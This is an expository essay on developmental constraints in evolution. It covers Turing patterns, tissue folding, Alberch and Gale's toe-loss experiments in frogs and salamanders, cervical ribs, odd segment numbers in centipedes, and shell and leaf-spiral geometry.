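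To model brain folding, Tallinen and colleagues used scans of a human fetal brain at 22 weeks, when it is still smooth, to make a gel copy with a separate outer layer. In solvent, the outer layer swelled more than the core and formed folds with a spacing and pattern similar to those of a real brain. The gel had no genes or nerve cells, so unequal growth and the right starting shape are enough to produce such folds. The experiment doesn't rule out other causes in the embryo, such as fluid pressure and tension in nerve fibres, which other researchers have proposed.

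The gut lengthens faster than the mesentery, the sheet that attaches it to the body wall, so it buckles into loops. According to Andrews and Priya, researchers can accurately predict the number and size of the loops in chicks, quails, finches and mice from the elasticity of the two tissues and the difference in their growth. The same physical rule therefore applies to birds and a mammal, with different values for each species. In the chick, the signalling protein BMP drives the unequal growth.

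Similar folds can also have different causes, so finding the same fold in two animals doesn't show that the same physics made it. The villi, small projections on the gut lining, form by buckling in the chick, but in the mouse, clusters of cells under the lining push it into shape. A mouse's heart tube buckles into a loop as it grows, while a zebrafish's heart tube loops even when researchers stop its cells from dividing.

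Physics may also leave the position of a fold undetermined. The fruit fly's wing disc forms three folds, always in the same places. In a computer model of the disc, folds form only if the tissue is mechanically unstable, has the right stiffness and is confined by the membrane below, but regional differences in growth determine where they appear.

### Turing patterns

In 1952 the mathematician Alan Turing showed that two diffusing substances can form a regular pattern from an almost uniform start, even though diffusion normally evens out differences. One substance must promote the production of both, and the other must hold back production of the first and diffuse faster than it.

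Newman and Comper explain the process with a row of cells. Suppose the amount of A rises slightly at one point by chance. The extra A leads to more A, so the peak grows, and also to more B. B spreads faster than A, so a short distance away there is extra B but hardly any extra A. The B there pushes A below its original level, and less A leads to less B. This repeats along the row and leaves a series of peaks and troughs. In some systems the pattern then stops changing, because production, breakdown and diffusion balance at every point.

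The spacing follows from the rates. Let a and b be small departures from the uniform amounts of A and B, and let p, q, r and s be positive constants:

da/dt = pa − qb + D_A × d²a/dx²

db/dt = ra − sb + D_B × d²b/dx²

D_A and D_B are the diffusion coefficients. Without diffusion, the uniform state must be stable, which requires s > p and qr > ps. When conditions only just allow a pattern, the distance between peaks is

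λ = 2π × (D_A × D_B/(qr − ps))^(1/4)

If both substances diffuse four times as fast, the peaks are twice as far apart. The size of the tissue doesn't appear in the formula, so a larger tissue has more peaks rather than wider ones.

James Murray, another mathematician, applied this kind of reasoning to animal coats. If one treats an embryo's tail as a tube of skin, a pattern that varies around the tube has to join up with itself, so the circumference must hold a whole number of wavelengths. A thick tail has room for peaks both around and along it, which gives spots. If the circumference is shorter than one wavelength, the pattern can vary only along the tail, which gives rings. So a tapering tail may have spots near the body and rings near the tip, as a cheetah's does. Murray predicted that a spotted animal could have a striped tail, but not the other way round.

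This would be a strong constraint on form, and it follows largely from geometry. But it assumes that a Turing mechanism makes the pattern and the same rates apply over the whole skin. A lineage whose rates differed between body and tail could break the rule.

A regular pattern is also weak evidence of a Turing mechanism. The early fruit fly embryo has evenly spaced stripes of cells in which certain genes are active, and these stripes help divide the body into segments. The biologist Hans Meinhardt showed that a Turing-like model could produce the stripes. But one of these genes, *even-skipped*, has stretches of DNA that respond to proteins marking particular positions in the embryo. When researchers deleted some of these stretches, specific stripes disappeared. A pure Turing mechanism would not need separate instructions for each stripe.

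Newman and Comper allow for both explanations, suggesting that a Turing mechanism may have made rough stripes in an ancestor and that evolution then added more precise controls. They make a similar proposal for the vertebrate limb, where the number of parallel bones increases from the shoulder outwards. As the unpatterned tissue at the tip changes size, a different number of chemical peaks would fit into it. This could explain the number of parallel bones but not why the radius differs from the ulna, which they think requires more specialised genetic controls.

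### Physics and the first animals

In 2000, Newman and the biologist Gerd Müller made the much bolder claim that physics produced the first animal body plans, and that genes evolved later to make these plans reliable. Body plans are the basic layouts that distinguish groups such as insects and vertebrates. According to *Developmental mechanisms* (Newman, 2002), which restates the claim, the first multicellular organisms were clusters of cells whose genes had evolved mainly for life as single cells. These clusters would have formed layers if their cells differed in stickiness, and repeated parts if reactions and diffusion interacted in the right way.

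Animals with the same genes could then have had different bodies, depending on temperature or food. Newman imagines an animal that develops zero, seven or 25 segments at different temperatures. If seven suited its way of life, a mutation that produced seven at every temperature would spread. The form would have appeared before its genetic control, the reverse of the usual order.

He looks for traces of this flexibility in living species. The fungus *Candida albicans* grows as single cells or as long filaments, depending on its surroundings. Deleting both copies of one gene makes it grow only as filaments, so a genetic change can fix a form that the environment used to trigger. Mice provide an example closer to body plans. One inbred strain usually has five lumbar vertebrae and another six, and hybrids between them tend to have their mother's number. When McLaren and Michie moved hybrid embryos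 from five-vertebra mothers into the wombs of the six-vertebra strain, the embryos tended to develop six. Conditions in the womb can therefore affect the number of vertebrae, but a difference of one vertebra in a modern mammal is very weak evidence about how vertebrae originated.

The claim also implies that evolution could have made sudden jumps. A small change in surface tension or in a reaction rate can switch a tissue from one arrangement to another, so a population might cross an empty region of morphospace without passing through intermediate forms. The standard objection is that mutations with large effects are nearly always harmful. Newman accepts this for modern species, whose development has become tightly integrated, but not for the first animals, which were loosely organised.

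His account is difficult to test. If a modern embryo uses a generic mechanism, that supports the account. If the embryo uses elaborate genetic controls instead, he can say that they replaced a generic mechanism long ago, as the microtubules may have done in the frog egg. The evidence shows that physical processes can produce layers, folds and repeated parts, and that many embryos still use them, but it doesn't establish that these structures first arose this way.

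Newman and Comper also think that "constraint" is too weak a word for what physics does. In their view, physical effects generate the forms, and genes often constrain them. The disagreement is partly about vocabulary, since the 1985 definition already covers biases that help a lineage produce something new.

### Physics through evolved materials

Newman (2011) argues in *The Developmental Specificity of Physical Mechanisms* that physical laws, though the same for every animal, affect different materials differently. Light passes through glass but scatters from stone. Likewise, a cluster of cells is subject to a particular physical effect only if it has the right molecules, and a lineage that inherits the molecules also inherits the effect. Newman is replying to critics, who often conclude that only genes can explain why a fly differs from a frog, because universal laws cannot do so by themselves.

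Newman and Bhat (2008), in *Dynamical patterning modules*, developed this idea into a list of pairings. A dynamical patterning module is a set of gene products together with the physical process that they bring into play. Newman describes several in animals:

| Molecules | Physical process | What it helps to form |
|---|---|---|
| Cadherins and other surface proteins | Adhesion | Clusters of cells |
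| Surface proteins in differing amounts | Separation into phases, as in oil and water | Layers of tissue |
| Notch signalling proteins | Inhibition between neighbouring cells | Different cell types side by side |
| Signals that promote their own production, kept in check by Notch | A Turing-like process | Limb bones, teeth, feathers and hair follicles |
| Proteins whose levels rise and fall, with diffusing signals | Synchronised oscillation | The blocks of tissue along a vertebrate's back |

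Many of the genes involved are older than animals. Choanoflagellates are the closest single-celled relatives of animals, and some species have genes for cadherins. This fits Newman's account of the first clusters, since existing proteins would have had new physical effects as soon as cells stayed together. It also supports an objection to calling those effects universal. If surface tension shapes tissue only through molecules that a lineage has evolved, a lineage without them won't respond the same way.

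Not all tissue sorts like a liquid, and plants are the clearest example. Benítez, Hernández-Hernández and colleagues (2018) explain in *Dynamical Patterning Modules, Biogeneric Materials, and the Evolution of Multicellular Plants* that most plant cells have rigid walls, which bind them firmly to their neighbours. The cells generally cannot crawl past one another, so they do not sort as animal cells do. Plant tissue behaves more like a deformable solid, which can bud and branch. Fungi are similar.

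Benítez, Newman and colleagues call living tissue "biogeneric" rather than generic. An animal tissue flows like a liquid, but its cells move by means of protein filaments instead of random molecular motion. The group concludes that physics and genetics always act together to shape an organism.

This is a good answer to the view that only genes matter, but it weakens the case for a universal constraint. As with diffusion and body size, the physical law holds everywhere but shapes only lineages with the right kind of material.

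In recent work, researchers have mostly stopped asking whether physics or genes shape an embryo. Harrison, Hamant and Saunders (2026), in *The role of geometry in morphogenesis*, argue that even a complete list of the molecules in a group of cells would not be enough to predict the tissue's shape without also knowing the forces on it and the boundaries around it. In a fruit fly embryo, for example, a patch of future gut moves around the sharply curved end of the egg. The curvature of the eggshell helps steer it, because the motor protein myosin responds to the tissue's shape. Mechanical forces can also change which genes are active, so genes and forces affect each other.

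*A cross-tissue physicochemical causal chain underlying vertebrate mandibular morphogenesis* (Hosoda, Ohtsuka and colleagues, 2026) traces such an interaction in the zebrafish jaw. The lower jaw begins as two masses of loosely packed cells, which lengthen towards the midline and fuse. Meanwhile, a sheet of mouth-lining cells folds around them. The researchers found that Shh, a signalling protein mostly from the nearby neural tube, gives the cells of this sheet a direction. Myosin then gathers along particular edges of the cells, the cells change places, and the sheet folds.

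The fold depends on the motor protein myosin, not on buckling caused by growth. When the researchers stopped cell division, the sheet still folded and the two masses fused in every embryo. When they blocked myosin with a drug, the masses fused in none of 14 embryos, compared with 13 of 13 untreated ones. The drug reached the whole embryo, so they also used a laser to switch on a faulty form of myosin in and around the sheet on one side of the head. On that side the sheet folded poorly, and the cells beneath it moved less towards the midline. The fold affects the neighbouring tissue by changing the space available to it, but it forms only because a signal and myosin have already organised the sheet.

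## Constraints that belong to one lineage

Frogs and salamanders have both lost toes repeatedly during their evolution, but frogs tend to lose the innermost toe and salamanders the outermost. The same physics acts on both groups, and it is hard to see why an inner toe would be useless to frogs and an outer one to salamanders. The difference seems to come from how the foot develops in each group.

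### Which toe goes first

In papers from 1983 and 1985, Pere Alberch and Emily Gale reported what happens when a limb bud, the small outgrowth that becomes a leg, has too few cells. *The Logic of Monsters* (Sánchez Arteaga, 2024) describes how they treated larvae of the African clawed frog, *Xenopus laevis*, and of a salamander, the axolotl (*Ambystoma mexicanum*), with colchicine, a drug that stops cells from dividing. Two Swiss biologists, Alfred Bretscher and Pierre-André Tschumi, had already used the drug to remove toes from the frog. By also treating a salamander, Alberch and Gale could see whether the same injury had the same effect in another lineage.

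Alberch and Gale anaesthetised each larva, pricked its left limb bud in four places with a tungsten needle, and covered the bud for 25 minutes with filter paper soaked in colchicine. A piece of tin foil kept the drug off the rest of the body. The right foot developed normally and served as a comparison. To check that the needle itself was not causing any changes, they gave control buds the same punctures but used a salt solution instead of the drug. Over the next nine weeks they drew both feet every five to seven days and measured their areas. They also set aside five frogs every seven days and three axolotls every five days to follow the growth of the skeleton.

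More than 90% of the animals survived, and about a third of the treated feet in each species lost a toe. With the toes numbered from the inner side of the foot, the results were:

| | Frogs | Salamanders |
|---|---|---|
| Order in which toes form | 4 and 5, then 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2, then 3, 4, 5 |
| Lost after colchicine | Mostly 1 | Only 5 |
| Lost in related species | 1 | 5 and 4 |

In both groups, the last toe to form is the first to disappear, as *The role of timing in the development and evolution of the limb* notes. The simplest explanation is that a limb bud makes its toes in sequence from a limited supply of cells. If the supply runs short, the last toe doesn't form. Some feet kept all their toes but lost individual toe bones. Nuño de la Rosa and Müller (2024) report in *The legacy and evolvability of Pere Alberch's ideas* that these losses also largely matched the pattern in related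 species.

Many different mutations could therefore have the same result. A mutation that slows cell division could leave the bud with too few cells, and so could one that changes how cells stick together or migrate. Selection for a smaller body might do the same. The opposite happens in cats with extra toes, where mutations that affect the signalling protein Shh keep cells dividing in the area where the last toes form. The extra toes appear mostly on that side of the paw.

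Colchicine removes an axolotl's outer toes. *Inhibition of Sonic Hedgehog Signaling Leads to Posterior Digit Loss* (2007) reports the same kind of loss after a different drug blocked the Shh pathway. The bias toward losing the outer toes therefore doesn't depend on one way of damaging the limb.

A shortage of cells has a similar effect in both groups, but the order in which toes form, which determines the missing toe, is specific to each lineage. Salamanders are unusual, since most other five-toed vertebrates start from the outer side of the foot. According to *An orphan gene is necessary for preaxial digit formation*, a salamander's inner digits need a gene called Prod1. It is an orphan gene, meaning that it has no recognisable relatives in other groups, so at least part of how salamanders build a limb seems to be unique to them.

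The variant feet fell into a few patterns instead of spreading out evenly, as Alberch expected of the fruit flies in his thought experiment. Fewer than one animal in ten died, so early death is unlikely to have hidden many other patterns. The experiment is good evidence that development biases which toes go missing. Alberch took it as evidence that development matters more than selection in determining form, but it doesn't show that, because selection may decide whether a lineage loses a toe at all.

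Biologists also disagree about how toes disappear in evolution. Galis argues that organs usually vanish because they stop developing at ever earlier stages and then degenerate. Horse and cow embryos, for example, still begin with five clusters of cells in each foot, one for each digit, and then lose some of them. Nuño de la Rosa and Müller reply that Alberch wanted to know why frogs and salamanders lose different toes, which degeneration does not explain. They add that a rudimentary toe may stop growing because its cells stop dividing, as Alberch predicted. The two accounts are compatible on this point, since the rudimentary toe that shrinks is usually the last one to form.

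### Seven neck vertebrae

Even a giraffe has only seven neck vertebrae, each very long. But mammalian embryos often develop a different arrangement. In humans, the most common variant is a cervical rib, a partial rib on the seventh vertebra, which makes that vertebra resemble the first chest vertebra.

About 1% of people have a cervical rib. Galis reports that about 50% of fetuses and infants that have died have one, and that about 90% of individuals with a cervical rib are dead at birth. The constraint comes from the harmful side effects associated with the variant, rather than from a failure to produce it.

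These percentages fit together if about 15% of pregnancies end in the death of the fetus or infant. Half of those deaths would involve a cervical rib, which is 7.5% of all pregnancies. Of the 85% that survive, 1% would have one, which adds 0.85%. So of all the individuals with a cervical rib, the share that die would be

7.5/(7.5 + 0.85) ≈ 0.90

Galis estimates that about 8% of human conceptions end in death after disturbances of this kind. The estimate depends on whether the dead fetuses and infants that doctors examined were typical of all those that die. It is too high if doctors are more likely to examine malformed ones.

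A small extra rib would hardly kill anyone by itself. Galis treats it as a sign that something went wrong early, when the embryo was forming its organs. During that period the embryo sets up its head-to-tail pattern and left and right sides, divides its back into segments, and moves cells to new places. These processes share signals and affect one another, so a mutation that shifts the boundary between neck and chest is likely to disturb other organs too. People with cervical ribs often have defects of the heart, nervous system, or urinary and reproductive organs. Those who survive birth are more likely than other people to have had a childhood tumour.

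A study of about 1,300 dead fetuses and infants supports this account. About 98% of those with defects in the segments of the spine also had cervical ribs or similar changes to their vertebrae. Cervical ribs also tended to occur with defects in the body's left-right arrangement and along its midline.

These associations don't prove that every inherited change in the neck must do such damage. Some of the embryos may have been exposed to something in the womb, such as a toxin, that could cause both a cervical rib and a heart defect without any mutation. A comparison with the chest gives better evidence. The number of chest vertebrae is set later, and Galis reports that human variants in that number have no significant association with birth defects and face much weaker selection. If every change to the spine were harmful, the chest variants should be about as harmful as the neck ones. Galis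 proposed this explanation and took part in much of the research behind it, so tests by other groups would be valuable.

Sloths and manatees are exceptions to the rule that mammals have seven neck vertebrae. Both often have skeletal abnormalities like those of humans with an unusual number of neck vertebrae, so the change still has side effects. Galis thinks these side effects do little harm because the animals are so inactive. A low metabolic rate may also protect them from cancer, though the evidence for this is better in manatees than in sloths.

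Swans have 22 to 25 neck vertebrae. Galis gives two possible reasons why the number can vary so much more in birds than in mammals. Birds have low cancer rates despite their high metabolic rates, and the boundary between neck and chest forms later in development in long-necked birds. Both reasons are plausible, but an explanation with so many ways to account for exceptions is hard to refute. It would be more convincing if someone used it to predict an exception before finding one.

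### Odd numbers of legs

Geophilomorph centipedes are long and thin, with one pair of legs on each leg-bearing segment. According to *Early embryonic determination of the sexual dimorphism in segment number*, the number of these segments ranges from 27 to 191 between species and is always odd. British *Strigamia maritima* have between 43 and 53, and females typically have two more than males. In some other species, the sexes differ by as many as 16. It is hard to imagine a way of life in which 47 or 49 pairs of legs work well but 48 do not, so selection for a particular number is unlikely to explain why the number is always odd.

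The proposed explanation is that the embryo makes segments two at a time. Brena and Akam (2013), in *An analysis of segmentation dynamics throughout embryogenesis in the centipede Strigamia maritima*, followed the activity of several genes, including *Delta* and a version of *even-skipped*, a gene that forms stripes in fruit flies. Near the rear of the embryo, around the future opening of the gut, each gene switches on and off in cycles. Each cycle leaves a ring of cells in which the gene stays active, and each new ring forms two segments behind the last. Later, a new stripe appears between neighboring rings, so that every segment has a stripe.

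During this phase the embryo adds a visible segment every 3.2 hours, so one cycle should take about 6.4 hours. If an embryo goes through c cycles and makes s segments in some other way, its total is

n = 2c + s

An extra cycle adds two segments. The total is always odd if s is odd and never varies.

Brena and Akam worked out this process from preserved embryos, which they arranged by age, because they could not film it in living ones. A few abnormal embryos supported their sequence, because one side of the body was slightly ahead of the other and showed the next step of the cycle.

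However, Brena and Akam also found that the cycles stop at about the 39th leg-bearing segment. The last ten or so segments form one at a time, at about 1.6 per day, down from 7.5. They acknowledge that this undermines their earlier explanation of the odd numbers, because a single extra segment at the end would make the total even. They can keep that explanation only by assuming that every animal forms the same number of segments singly.

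Some evidence supports this. The last ring to produce two segments was usually the one for the 38th or the 40th segment. This difference of one cycle suggests that at least some of the variation between animals arises while segments are forming in pairs. Lithobiomorph centipedes, which have shorter bodies, appear to form all their trunk segments singly, and every species has exactly 15 leg-bearing segments. Fixed numbers are common in other short-bodied arthropods too. Long-bodied centipedes may therefore have evolved from ancestors with a fixed, odd number of segments by gaining a way to add more in pairs.

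This history is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the number of singly formed segments never varies. Galis gives the simpler explanation that each cycle makes two segments and only the number of cycles varies, but doesn't mention the singly formed ones. If the paired mechanism is right, centipedes with an even number of segments don't exist because embryos don't make them, whereas human embryos do make cervical ribs. That would make the odd-number rule very hard to break, even though the number of segments changes easily.

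### Why early steps are hard to change

A mutation could in principle change the order in which toes form or the number of segments made in each cycle, yet such features can last for many millions of years. The usual explanation is that later steps in development come to depend on earlier ones, as the neural tube depends on the notochord.

Suppose that a mutation in an early step affects k later processes, and that each has a 90% chance of working properly afterwards. If these chances are independent, the probability that all of them work is

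0.9^k

If a mutation has a 90% chance of leaving each process it affects unharmed, and the processes are independent, the chance that it harms none of them is about 12% with 20 processes and about 0.5% with 50. Real processes are not independent, and nobody knows the true percentages, but the calculation shows how a mutation can be useful in one organ and still almost always harm the animal.

Related vertebrate species are most alike in the middle of development, when the organs begin to form. Embryologists call this period the phylotypic stage. The first cell divisions and the later stages both vary more, whereas the first stages should be the most alike if dependence simply built up from the start. Many studies of gene activity have found the same hourglass pattern in animals, and some have found it in plants and fungi, although a few support greater similarity at earlier stages.

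Galis explains the hourglass by how widely a disturbance can spread. The first few cells of an embryo are very similar and can replace one another, so an early injury either kills the embryo or does little lasting harm. At the phylotypic stage, a few signal sources control large parts of the body, and cells can no longer replace one another in this way. Later, the embryo has many local centres of control, so a fault in one region is less likely to affect another. Experiments on rodents fit this account. Harmful treatments caused more deaths and abnormalities during early organ formation than before or after it, and they tended to damage several organs at once.

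George von Dassow and colleagues instead suggested that the phylotypic stage in insects has stayed the same because its gene network is robust, so most mutations have no visible effect. Galis objects that mutations at this stage often have severe effects in both fruit flies and vertebrates. Robustness also should not preserve a form for very long, because mutations with no visible effect would accumulate and give selection more variation to act on when circumstances changed.

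Dependence on early steps also explains why animals often begin to make organs that they don't keep. Cavefish that are eyeless as adults form lenses as embryos before their eyes degenerate, and baleen whales begin to form teeth. If other parts of the embryo need the rudiment, a mutation that removes it does widespread damage, while one that stops its growth later may be almost harmless. A lineage can therefore lose the adult organ but still begin to form it in the embryo.

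### How firmly lineages are held

One of the broadest local constraints concerns cell division. Galis argues that a specialised animal cell, such as one in the lining of an organ, cannot divide unless it first loses its specialised form. The reason is a small structure called the centrosome, which helps to separate the chromosomes accurately during division. In most specialised cells, the centrosome supports a cilium, a hair-like projection that receives signals from other cells, and it cannot do both jobs at once.

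This constraint applies to nearly all animals, but it doesn't follow from physics. Some single-celled organisms have several structures of this kind, and can swim with one while using others to divide. In animal cells, extra centrosomes can pull the chromosomes in too many directions, and in experiments on fruit flies and mice they caused cancer. Evolution has therefore kept the number at one, even though a spare might seem to let a cell swim and divide at once.

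Planarian flatworms have lost the centrosome. At least one species divides its cells without one, perhaps because it has only eight chromosomes to separate. Planarians can regrow a whole body from a small piece, but they use unspecialised stem cells to do so. Losing the centrosome therefore doesn't seem to have freed their specialised cells to divide.

Constraints that depend on side effects are easier to break when those effects matter less. About 90% of humans with an extra finger or toe are dead at birth. But extra toes are common in cats and dogs, and some dog breed standards require them. Human care lets animals with abnormalities survive and breed, though they may not live as long.

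Something similar may have happened to a group of fishes called *Semionotus* when they colonised a new lake in what is now north-eastern America, about 200 million years ago. Early fossils from the lake have many abnormal scales along the back. These abnormalities later became less common, but some became part of the normal form of new species. Galis suggests that weak selection gives a variant time to lose its harmful side effects through further small mutations, which would let it survive when selection becomes strong again. The fossils cannot show whether the abnormal scales lost their harmful side effects.

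The limbs of amphibians suggest that a lineage can lose such a connection. In reptiles, birds and mammals, limb buds form early and depend on temporary structures, including the blocks of tissue along the embryo's back. Amphibians that go through metamorphosis form their limbs later, and transplant experiments show that their limb buds can develop largely independently of their surroundings. Galis thinks this independence explains why salamanders can regrow a lost leg and mammals cannot, because an adult no longer has the temporary structures that a mammal's limb bud needs. The same independence should also make a change in the number of toes less dangerous to an amphibian. The high survival rate in Alberch and Gale's experiments is consistent with this, although they put the drug only on the limb bud, while a mutation would be in every cell.

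## How biologists test which kind a constraint is

The colchicine experiments were informative because Alberch and Gale gave the same drug to two lineages and could see which part of the result differed between them. For most traits, biologists start with much less evidence, often only the absence of certain forms. That absence alone proves very little, as coiled shells show.

### Raup's shells

In the 1960s the palaeontologist David Raup described coiled shells with three numbers. He treated the opening of the shell as a curve that grows as it travels round an axis, leaving shell behind it. W is the factor by which the opening grows in each full turn, so after t turns its size is

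starting size × W^t

T measures how far the opening moves along the axis as it grows. D is the distance from the axis to the opening's inner edge, divided by the distance to its outer edge. A typical snail has a small W and a large T, while a clam has such a large W that its shell never completes a turn. Gould observes in *The Evolutionary Biology of Constraint* (1980) that changing these numbers can turn a snail into a clam, an ammonite (an extinct relative of squid) or a brachiopod (a sea animal with a hinged shell, not closely related to clams). If each number is plotted along one edge of a cube, living forms fill rather little of the cube.

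Geometry accounts for some of the lines one can draw in the cube. Take a flat spiral whose outer edge is now at distance R from the axis. Its inner edge is at D × R, and one turn earlier its outer edge was at R/W. Neighbouring turns touch if D × R is no greater than R/W, which means

D ≤ 1/W

If the opening doubles in size with each turn, the turns touch only when D is at most one half. Above that value the shell is an open coil with gaps between its turns, and few animals build one. The formula predicts when gaps appear but doesn't explain why such shells are rare. An open coil may break easily, so that selection removes it. A snail may need the previous turn as a surface to build on. Or few lineages may have happened to evolve in that direction. The diagram would look the same in all three cases because, as Amundson points out, such diagrams have no axis for fitness.

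The choice of axes can also create an empty region. If a plot shows the height of shells, their width and the ratio between the two, all the points must lie on a single surface, and the rest of the plot is empty however shells evolve. Filin (2026) argues that a standard measurement, the angle at the tip of a shell, has a similar fault. The angle follows from the slope of the shell's spiral and the rate at which it expands, so a pattern in the angle is not separate evidence about how shells evolve.

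To test whether a constraint is universal or specific to a lineage, biologists mainly compare distant lineages, disturb development while relaxing selection, try to break the constraint, or reproduce the form in non-living matter.

### Comparing distant lineages

A constraint that follows from physics should appear wherever the physical conditions for it exist, even in distantly related organisms. The best comparisons are between lineages that evolved the trait separately. Seaweeds and flies, for example, became multicellular independently, so they can't have inherited the packing of their cells from a shared multicellular ancestor. Cells in both average about six sides, which is good evidence for a geometrical cause.

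Comparing lineages is less helpful when they also share a selection pressure or an ancestor. Dolphins and tuna both have streamlined bodies because they face a similar selection pressure, and every species' proteins are made of L amino acids probably because all species share an ancestor. Adding more species doesn't solve the problem. Thousands of mammal species have seven neck vertebrae, but if they all inherited the number from one ancestor, they count as one observation.

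A difference between lineages is often easier to interpret than a similarity. Frogs and salamanders live under the same physics and lose different toes, so the difference must involve something specific to at least one group. But a lineage that seems to break a physical law may not meet the law's conditions. A large animal with a heart, for example, doesn't break the law of diffusion, because it doesn't rely on diffusion alone to move oxygen through its body.

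### Disturbing development without selection

The purest version of this test is Alberch's thought experiment of 1982, in which one cluster of animals breeds for many generations with almost no selection and a high mutation rate. If the descendants filled the gaps in morphospace, selection must have emptied them, but if they clustered again, development was the cause. A single species can contain more than one cluster. For example, ordinary *Drosophila melanogaster* could form one and the species' wingless mutants another.

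Alberch expected clusters, but he still thought selection would remove the forms that don't work and determine which of the others did best. Development would determine which forms were available.

Amundson compares Alberch's diagram with the geneticist Sewall Wright's adaptive landscapes, in which height represents fitness and populations climb towards the peaks. Treating Alberch's clusters as peaks assumes that selection made them. Breeding without selection removes the fitness differences that create peaks, so any clusters that remained would need another explanation.

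A full version of the experiment would be very hard to carry out, and even a clear result could mislead, partly because a missing form may only be rare. If a form arises with probability p in each embryo, the chance of not seeing it in n embryos is (1 − p)^n, which is still 5% when p is about 3/n. If researchers examine 10,000 embryos without finding the form, it could still arise about three times in every 10,000 births. A wild population with 10,000 births per generation would then produce a few each generation, enough for selection to act on.

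The flies' variants might also be unlike those that evolution uses. Mutagens and drugs mostly do damage, whereas a lineage may reach a new form through many small changes. According to Nuño de la Rosa and Müller, however, Alberch expected a developing system to produce the same limited set of outcomes whether a mutation, the environment or an experimenter disturbed it. Biologists can test this by disturbing the same kind of embryo in several ways. The loss of a salamander's outer toes after treatment with either of two quite different drugs supports his prediction in that case.

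Nor can the experiment separate physics from history unless researchers repeat it on a lineage that develops differently.

### Trying to break the constraint

Biologists can also change one condition at a time, by surgery, drugs or selective breeding, and see whether the constraint still holds. If it doesn't, that condition was part of the cause.

*Phyllotaxis as a Dynamical Self Organizing Process* (Douady and Couder, 1996) describes an experiment in which the botanists Hernandez and Palmer isolated the central region of developing flower heads, so that florets formed there without older ones beside them to influence their positions. The florets were disordered instead of forming the usual spirals. Regular spirals therefore depend on the organs that formed earlier. In other experiments, chemical treatment changed the number of spirals on growing shoots. A change in how far each organ had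 moved before the next one formed could explain this.

Breaking a constraint is more informative than failing to break it, because a failure may only mean that nobody has tried the right method. A constraint's resistance to these attempts also shows how strongly it binds the organisms tested, not how widely it applies. An experimenter who removed the notochord from vertebrate embryos would find it indispensable every time, and might wrongly conclude that all animals need one.

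When an experiment moves a limit, biologists can mistake a change in conditions for evidence that no physical law sets the limit. Extra oxygen doubled the share of respiring cells in snowflake yeast, but oxygen still diffused through the clusters as before. The experiment moved the limit by changing one of the quantities in the diffusion equation.

### Reproducing the form in non-living matter

If a lifeless material takes on an organism's form, as the gel brain does, genes and ancestry aren't necessary to produce that form. Such a result shows that a physical process is enough, but not that embryos use that process. Two animals may make the same structure in different ways, as chicks and mice do with the villi of the gut.

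Local causes are most likely to be found in what the experimenter had to supply. The gel folded by itself, but people chose the stiffness of its layers and copied its starting shape from a human fetus. An embryo has to get both from its own development. The same reasoning applies to leaf spirals, which physicists have reproduced with drops of liquid.

### The shape of *Cerion*

The relation between whorl size and whorl number that Gould described in 1989, in shells of the land snail *Cerion*, depends on both kinds of constraint. Geometry requires larger whorls to be fewer in any shell of fixed height, but the fixed height and the three-phase pattern of growth are features of this genus. A snail whose adult size varied freely could have whorls that were both large and numerous.

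An older puzzle about the same snails shows how easily geometry and habits of growth can be confused. Gould's *Morphological channeling by structural constraint* (1984) surveyed all known kinds of *Cerion* and found that some have a narrow "smokestack" shell, more than three times as high as it is wide. These shells occur only in dwarfs and giants, although snails of normal size are far more common. The shape evolved once in giants and at least seven times in dwarfs.

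Gould's explanation was that *Cerion* has a phase of growth in which the shell gets taller but not wider. A snail becomes a smokestack by growing more whorls in this phase, relative to its size. Giants add extra whorls of normal size, while dwarfs grow the normal number of small whorls on a narrow shell. He argued that snails of normal size can't become smokestacks in either way, so the empty middle of the size range results from *Cerion*'s fixed growth pattern and the geometry of spirals. He did not think the tall spire itself gave the snails any special advantage.

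Stone (1996), in *Computer-Simulated Shell Size and Shape Variation in the Caribbean Land Snail Genus Cerion*, tried to generate the missing shells with a computer model. The model produced a continuous range of sizes and shapes that included them. It also produced several routes to the smokestack form, not just the two Gould had identified, and each could run in either direction. Stone concluded that geometry does not explain the missing forms, and that biologists would need a reliable family tree to tell which routes the snails had taken.

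The two results are compatible. Gould's survey is good evidence that shape depends on size in *Cerion*. Smokestacks have evolved repeatedly in dwarfs, which suggests that dwarfs evolve this shape easily, though all these snails belong to one genus and so share much of their development. Stone's simulation shows that the geometry of coiling alone can't explain the gap. The gap could still result from how *Cerion* grows, since a computer can draw shells that no living snail can grow, or from selection against the intermediate forms.

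### Leaf spirals and magnetic drops

The scales of a pine cone lie along two sets of spirals, one clockwise and one anticlockwise. The numbers of spirals in the two sets are usually neighbours in the Fibonacci series (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21, ...), in which each number is the sum of the previous two. Leaves around a stem and florets in a sunflower follow the same pattern. In a survey of 12,000 observations from 650 species of seed plants, over 91% had Fibonacci spirals.

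The biologist D'Arcy Thompson thought that the pattern had mathematical causes and that natural selection had no place in explaining it, but as *Farey numbers and the magnetic cactus* remarks, he didn't say what those causes were. The botanist Wilhelm Hofmeister, who watched shoots grow under a microscope, had proposed a promising one in 1868. He suggested that new organs form at regular intervals around the edge of the growing tip, each in the largest space left by the earlier ones, and then move away from the tip as the shoot grows.

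In an experiment first reported in 1992, Douady and Couder built a system that followed Hofmeister's rule. They filled a dish 8 centimetres wide with silicone oil and placed it in a magnetic field that was weakest at the centre. Drops of magnetic liquid fell at regular intervals onto a small bump in the middle. The field drew the drops slowly outwards, which took the place of growth. It also made them repel one another, so each new drop rolled off the bump into the largest gap.

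The pattern depended on one number:

G = V × T/R

V is the drops' outward speed, T is the time between drops, and R is the radius of the central region where the drops still push one another sideways. When G was about 1, each drop went directly opposite the last, like leaves that alternate on two sides of a stem. Just below 0.7, the angle between successive drops was about 150°. At 0.1 it was 139°, and the drops formed five spirals in one direction and eight in the other.

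A short calculation gives the point at which the alternating pattern fails. Put the new drop at distance 1 from the centre, and suppose that older drops move outwards by a factor x in each interval. The last drop is at distance x on the opposite side, so it is x + 1 away from the new one. The drop before that is at x² on the same side, and so x² − 1 away. They are equally close when

x² − 1 = x + 1

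which gives x = 2. If x is any smaller, the older drop is the nearer one and pushes the new drop off the line to one side. When speed rises in proportion to distance from the centre, as it does near the tip of a shoot, G is the natural logarithm of x, so the pattern should change at ln 2, or about 0.69.

Plants can have the same G as the drops, though they are smaller and grow much more slowly. In the dish, typical values were a second between drops, a central radius of a centimetre, and an outward speed of a centimetre per second. In a shoot, a new leaf may form about once a day on a tip a tenth of a millimetre in radius, and the leaves move outwards at a thousandth of a micrometre per second. Both combinations give a G of about 1. Douady and Couder also simulated the process with several other laws of repulsion and outward motion, and the patterns were essentially the same, so the spirals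 don't depend on magnetism.

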